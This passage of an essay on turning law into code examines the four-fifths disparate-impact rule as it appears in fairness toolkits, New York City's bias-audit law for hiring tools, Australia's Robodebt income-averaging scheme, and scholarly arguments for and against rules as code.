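| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | Pass | 12.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fail | 0.9 |

The second employer selected 900 fewer people from group B. Chance can't plausibly explain that, but the employer passes. The third fails after selecting only two fewer, which is very weak evidence of anything.

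The agencies anticipated both problems. Under the same paragraph, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and it is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive made the pool of applicants unusual. A program can calculate statistical significance, but someone still has to judge whether a difference matters in practice and whether the pool was unusual.

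Without those exceptions, the ratio is often wrong. An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, found that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair employers. For example, if an employer with ten applicants in each group decides whether to hire each one by tossing a fair coin, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 56% of the time.

The result also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests for police officers, about 1.3% of Black officers' tests were positive, compared with 0.3% of white officers' tests. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.99, which is nearly equal, but Black officers failed more than four times as often. The appeals court held that the statistically significant difference was enough for an initial showing of disparate impact, regardless of the result under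 the four-fifths rule.

### How the ratio lost its context

Computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a definition. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces the change to a formula that Michael Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. Under that formula, a data set "has disparate impact" if one group's rate of good outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's.

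The formula drops the guidelines' words "generally" and "evidence", which turns a reason to investigate into a finding. It applies to any decision, not just employment decisions, and compares each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 40% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 36% of another, the second minority's ratio is 0.9 under the formula but 0.6 under the guidelines. The two also differ when the ratio is exactly 0.8, as it would be if the third employer in the table had selected four people from group B instead of three. The formula treats that ratio as disparate impact, while the guidelines cover only ratios below or above four-fifths.

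Watkins and colleagues explain that statistics are only the first step in a disparate impact case in court. The parties can dispute which population to compare with and which test to use. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the business, and the other side can propose a less harmful alternative. A program that prints "disparate impact: no" leaves out all of these arguments.

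Six of the seven fairness toolkits that the researchers examined suggest the 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applies it to other measures, such as the false alarm rate, for which it has no legal basis. The researchers count at least 600,000 downloads across the toolkits, but well over half are of Fairlearn, the only one that suggests no threshold. Even so, one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

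Such measures then spread abroad through official tools. In *Risky Analysis* (2023), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. More than 38% mentioned, recommended or included at least one measure that Kaye and Dixon considered unsuitable. These measures included coded versions of the four-fifths rule, but also SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's output, so the share of tools with the four-fifths rule is lower. A company in a country that never adopted the American guidelines could still find 0.8 in an official tool and mistake it for the legal limit there.

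The number is also losing its legal basis in the United States. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, and that unequal results should matter only as a sign of probable intent. The third employer in the table, for example, could escape the rule by picking one more person from group B solely to change the ratio. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long enforced disparate impact as Congress wrote it, and that the department's opinion relies heavily on a concurrence no other justice joined.

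The opinion does not bind courts, and Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims. But the federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the Commission's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. A toolkit downloaded in 2022 still contains the 0.8, but an encoder who had recorded its source would at least know that it needed rechecking.

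### New York's duty to publish a ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* makes a similar calculation compulsory for automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. It requires a "bias audit", defined as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the ratios between them. The employer must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

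The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit duty, although it may still be breaking discrimination law. Having no minimum avoids the false precision of a fixed limit, but a program could then report full compliance with the audit duty for a tool that clearly disadvantages one group.

The choice of data matters as well. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* stresses that employers have to account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. Under the city's final rules, an audit may in some cases combine several employers' data, which can hide what happens at one of them:

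| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 510 of 1,100 | 0.93 |

If the small employer published the combined figure, its applicants would not know that the software selected group B at less than half the rate of group A.

The definition of a covered tool has caused more trouble than the arithmetic. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the test in the city's rules:

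covered = the employer relies only on the tool's output OR gives it more weight than any other criterion OR uses it to overrule a human judgement

Under this wording, the law covers an employer that gives the software's score 51% of the weight and the recruiter's impression 49%, but not one that gives them 50% each. Few employers write down such weights, so many can decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

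Outsiders can't easily check that decision. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the ambiguity of a missing report, which may mean that an employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided its tool is not covered, so compliance was unknown for most of the 391.

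The city was not much better at checking the reports that did exist. The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about these tools never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

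This is partly an argument for encoding. A program would open the workbook every time, and could check in seconds whether a published summary is less than a year old, has a ratio for every group and contains correct arithmetic. But it could not tell whether an employer without a summary needed one. The department has now agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, where appropriate, to determine that. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, under a new commissioner with more money and staff (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

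### Robodebt: working code for an unlawful policy

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simplified rule can do on a large scale. By law, many welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government had annual income figures from the tax office, so from 2015 it increasingly divided these by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's income. If people could not show otherwise, it demanded money back.

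The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But another person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| Benefit period (13 fortnights) | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
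| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment in total | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but gets a demand for A$5,850. To dispute it, they may have to find payslips from years ago.

Witt and colleagues attribute the wrong debts to legal errors in the code, but errors in the code should be separated from errors in its specification. Some people complained that the system had counted one job twice because the employer appeared under two names. That is a coding fault, and a programmer can fix it. But the program did the averaging exactly as officials wanted, so it could have passed every test against its specification and still produced the A$5,850 debt in the table.

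The fault lay in the policy. In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that averaged income alone could not support the debt. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt. Automation removed most of the staff who might have phoned an employer first, and let the government send far more demands.

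### The dispute over hard-coding law

*Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded* (2014), by the Dutch legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes, argues that engineers would fail if they tried to turn the provisions of data protection law into code, because the provisions are too complex and depend too much on context. They wrote it while the EU was drafting the GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems. Koops and Leenes preferred to treat that duty as a way of thinking for designers. Their objection is convincing for a standard such as "proportionate" but much weaker for a requirement that an assessment be dated before the processing. A company that separates these two kinds of requirement can accept most of their argument and still write code for the second kind.

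Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who also works with computer scientists, raises a different objection in *Code-Driven Law* (2020). She argues that code freezes the future, because it applies today's reading of a law to situations its authors never imagined. Written law leaves a gap between the text and its application in which people can argue, and self-executing code closes that gap. This objection fits Robodebt well, since people received a demand before anyone had heard their side. It fits a compliance checker less well, because a checker only reports a result, which a person can overrule. But if managers refuse to release any product with a "not met" on its record, the checker's result is in effect the decision.

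Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell make this argument about discrimination law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that European courts have set no general threshold for how large a difference between groups must be to indicate discrimination. Judges decide case by case who should be compared with whom and what counts as a disadvantage.

The second employer from the four-fifths table shows why this is hard to avoid. Its test statistic of 12.8 looks conclusive, but its applicants may have wanted different jobs:

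| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) | 1,440 of 2,400 (60%) |
| Office jobs | 1,400 of 4,000 (35%) | 2,660 of 7,600 (35%) |
| All jobs | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,100 of 10,000 (41%) |

Within each kind of job, the two groups did equally well. That clears the employer if people chose freely where to apply, but if its website steered group B towards the office jobs, splitting the figures by job hides the discrimination. There is no statistical way to decide which table is right. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a measure of this kind, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for judges rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

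The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and a machine would turn it into a precise instruction for each situation, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective. A driver would see a speed limit calculated for that car, road and weather instead of one limit for everyone. This would remove much of the crudeness that Hart and Kaplow worried about, and AI has made the predictions this requires far easier to produce since 2017.

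But the machine needs a goal it can calculate with. Someone has to decide how many minutes of travel time are worth one injury when setting the speed limit, or how many saved hours of a recruiter's work justify one wrongly rejected applicant when designing the sorting software. The word "appropriate" leaves these trade-offs open, so a microdirective moves the judgement into the goal, where fewer people will notice it. A driver also can't easily challenge a limit that changes every few seconds.

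Supporters of rules as code argue more modestly that governments should publish an official machine-readable version of suitable laws alongside the text. *Cracking the Code* (2020), an OECD working paper by James Mohun and Alex Roberts, presents the idea. Supporters usually mention three benefits, none of which is automatic.

The first benefit of a rule is consistency. Human judgement varies a lot, as the legal experts' conflicting ratings in the study by Marino and colleagues showed, while a program would treat identical files identically. But the program would also repeat a mistake in every file it applied to, as Robodebt did, whereas one official's wrong decision at least does not affect other officials' cases. Consistency is therefore only worth having after someone has checked the program's reading of the law.

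The second is early notice, which is Kaplow's main argument for rules. A company that can run the official code on its own product can learn whether it complies before it spends money on a launch. This works only if the government publishes the code and stands by the results, and the disclaimers on today's tools show how reluctant agencies are to stand by them. Early notice also helps people who want to design around the limit, like the employer who sets the software's weight at exactly 50%.

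The third benefit is that coding a provision exposes its ambiguities, as disagreements between encodings of the same text have shown. This is probably the strongest of the three benefits, and even the critics have little reason to object to it. It helps lawmakers most before they pass a law, when they can still fix the text. They may also leave an ambiguity in deliberately for courts to resolve, in which case the code should keep both readings. A programmer who quietly picks one removes the room for interpretation that Hildebrandt wants to protect.

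Most supporters also accept a compromise in which the program checks the fixed conditions and people apply the standards. German hospital regulation already works roughly like this. A hospital may perform certain operations only if it expects to do a minimum number of them, and insurers can reject its forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Those doubts are much harder to encode than the minimum. Bae collected 7,845 decisions under these rules. Among hospitals below the minimum, the share that still had permission rose from 34% to 64% over the period he studied. A program that checked only the minimum would have been wrong about a growing share of these hospitals.

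A weakness of partial encoding is that the program selects which questions a person sees. In the Robodebt example, the income field contained a precise number, so nothing marked it as doubtful. A reviewer who looked only at the "unknown" results would never have opened the file. The reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the "met" and "not met" results and have the power to change them.

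Applicants also need a way to challenge the rule. If the sorting software rejects someone because of a fixed condition, such as a missing certificate, the employer should say which condition it was and let the applicant explain why it should not apply. A recruiter who accepts the explanation has found an exception that whoever encoded the rule missed, and can report it so that it can be added to the next version.
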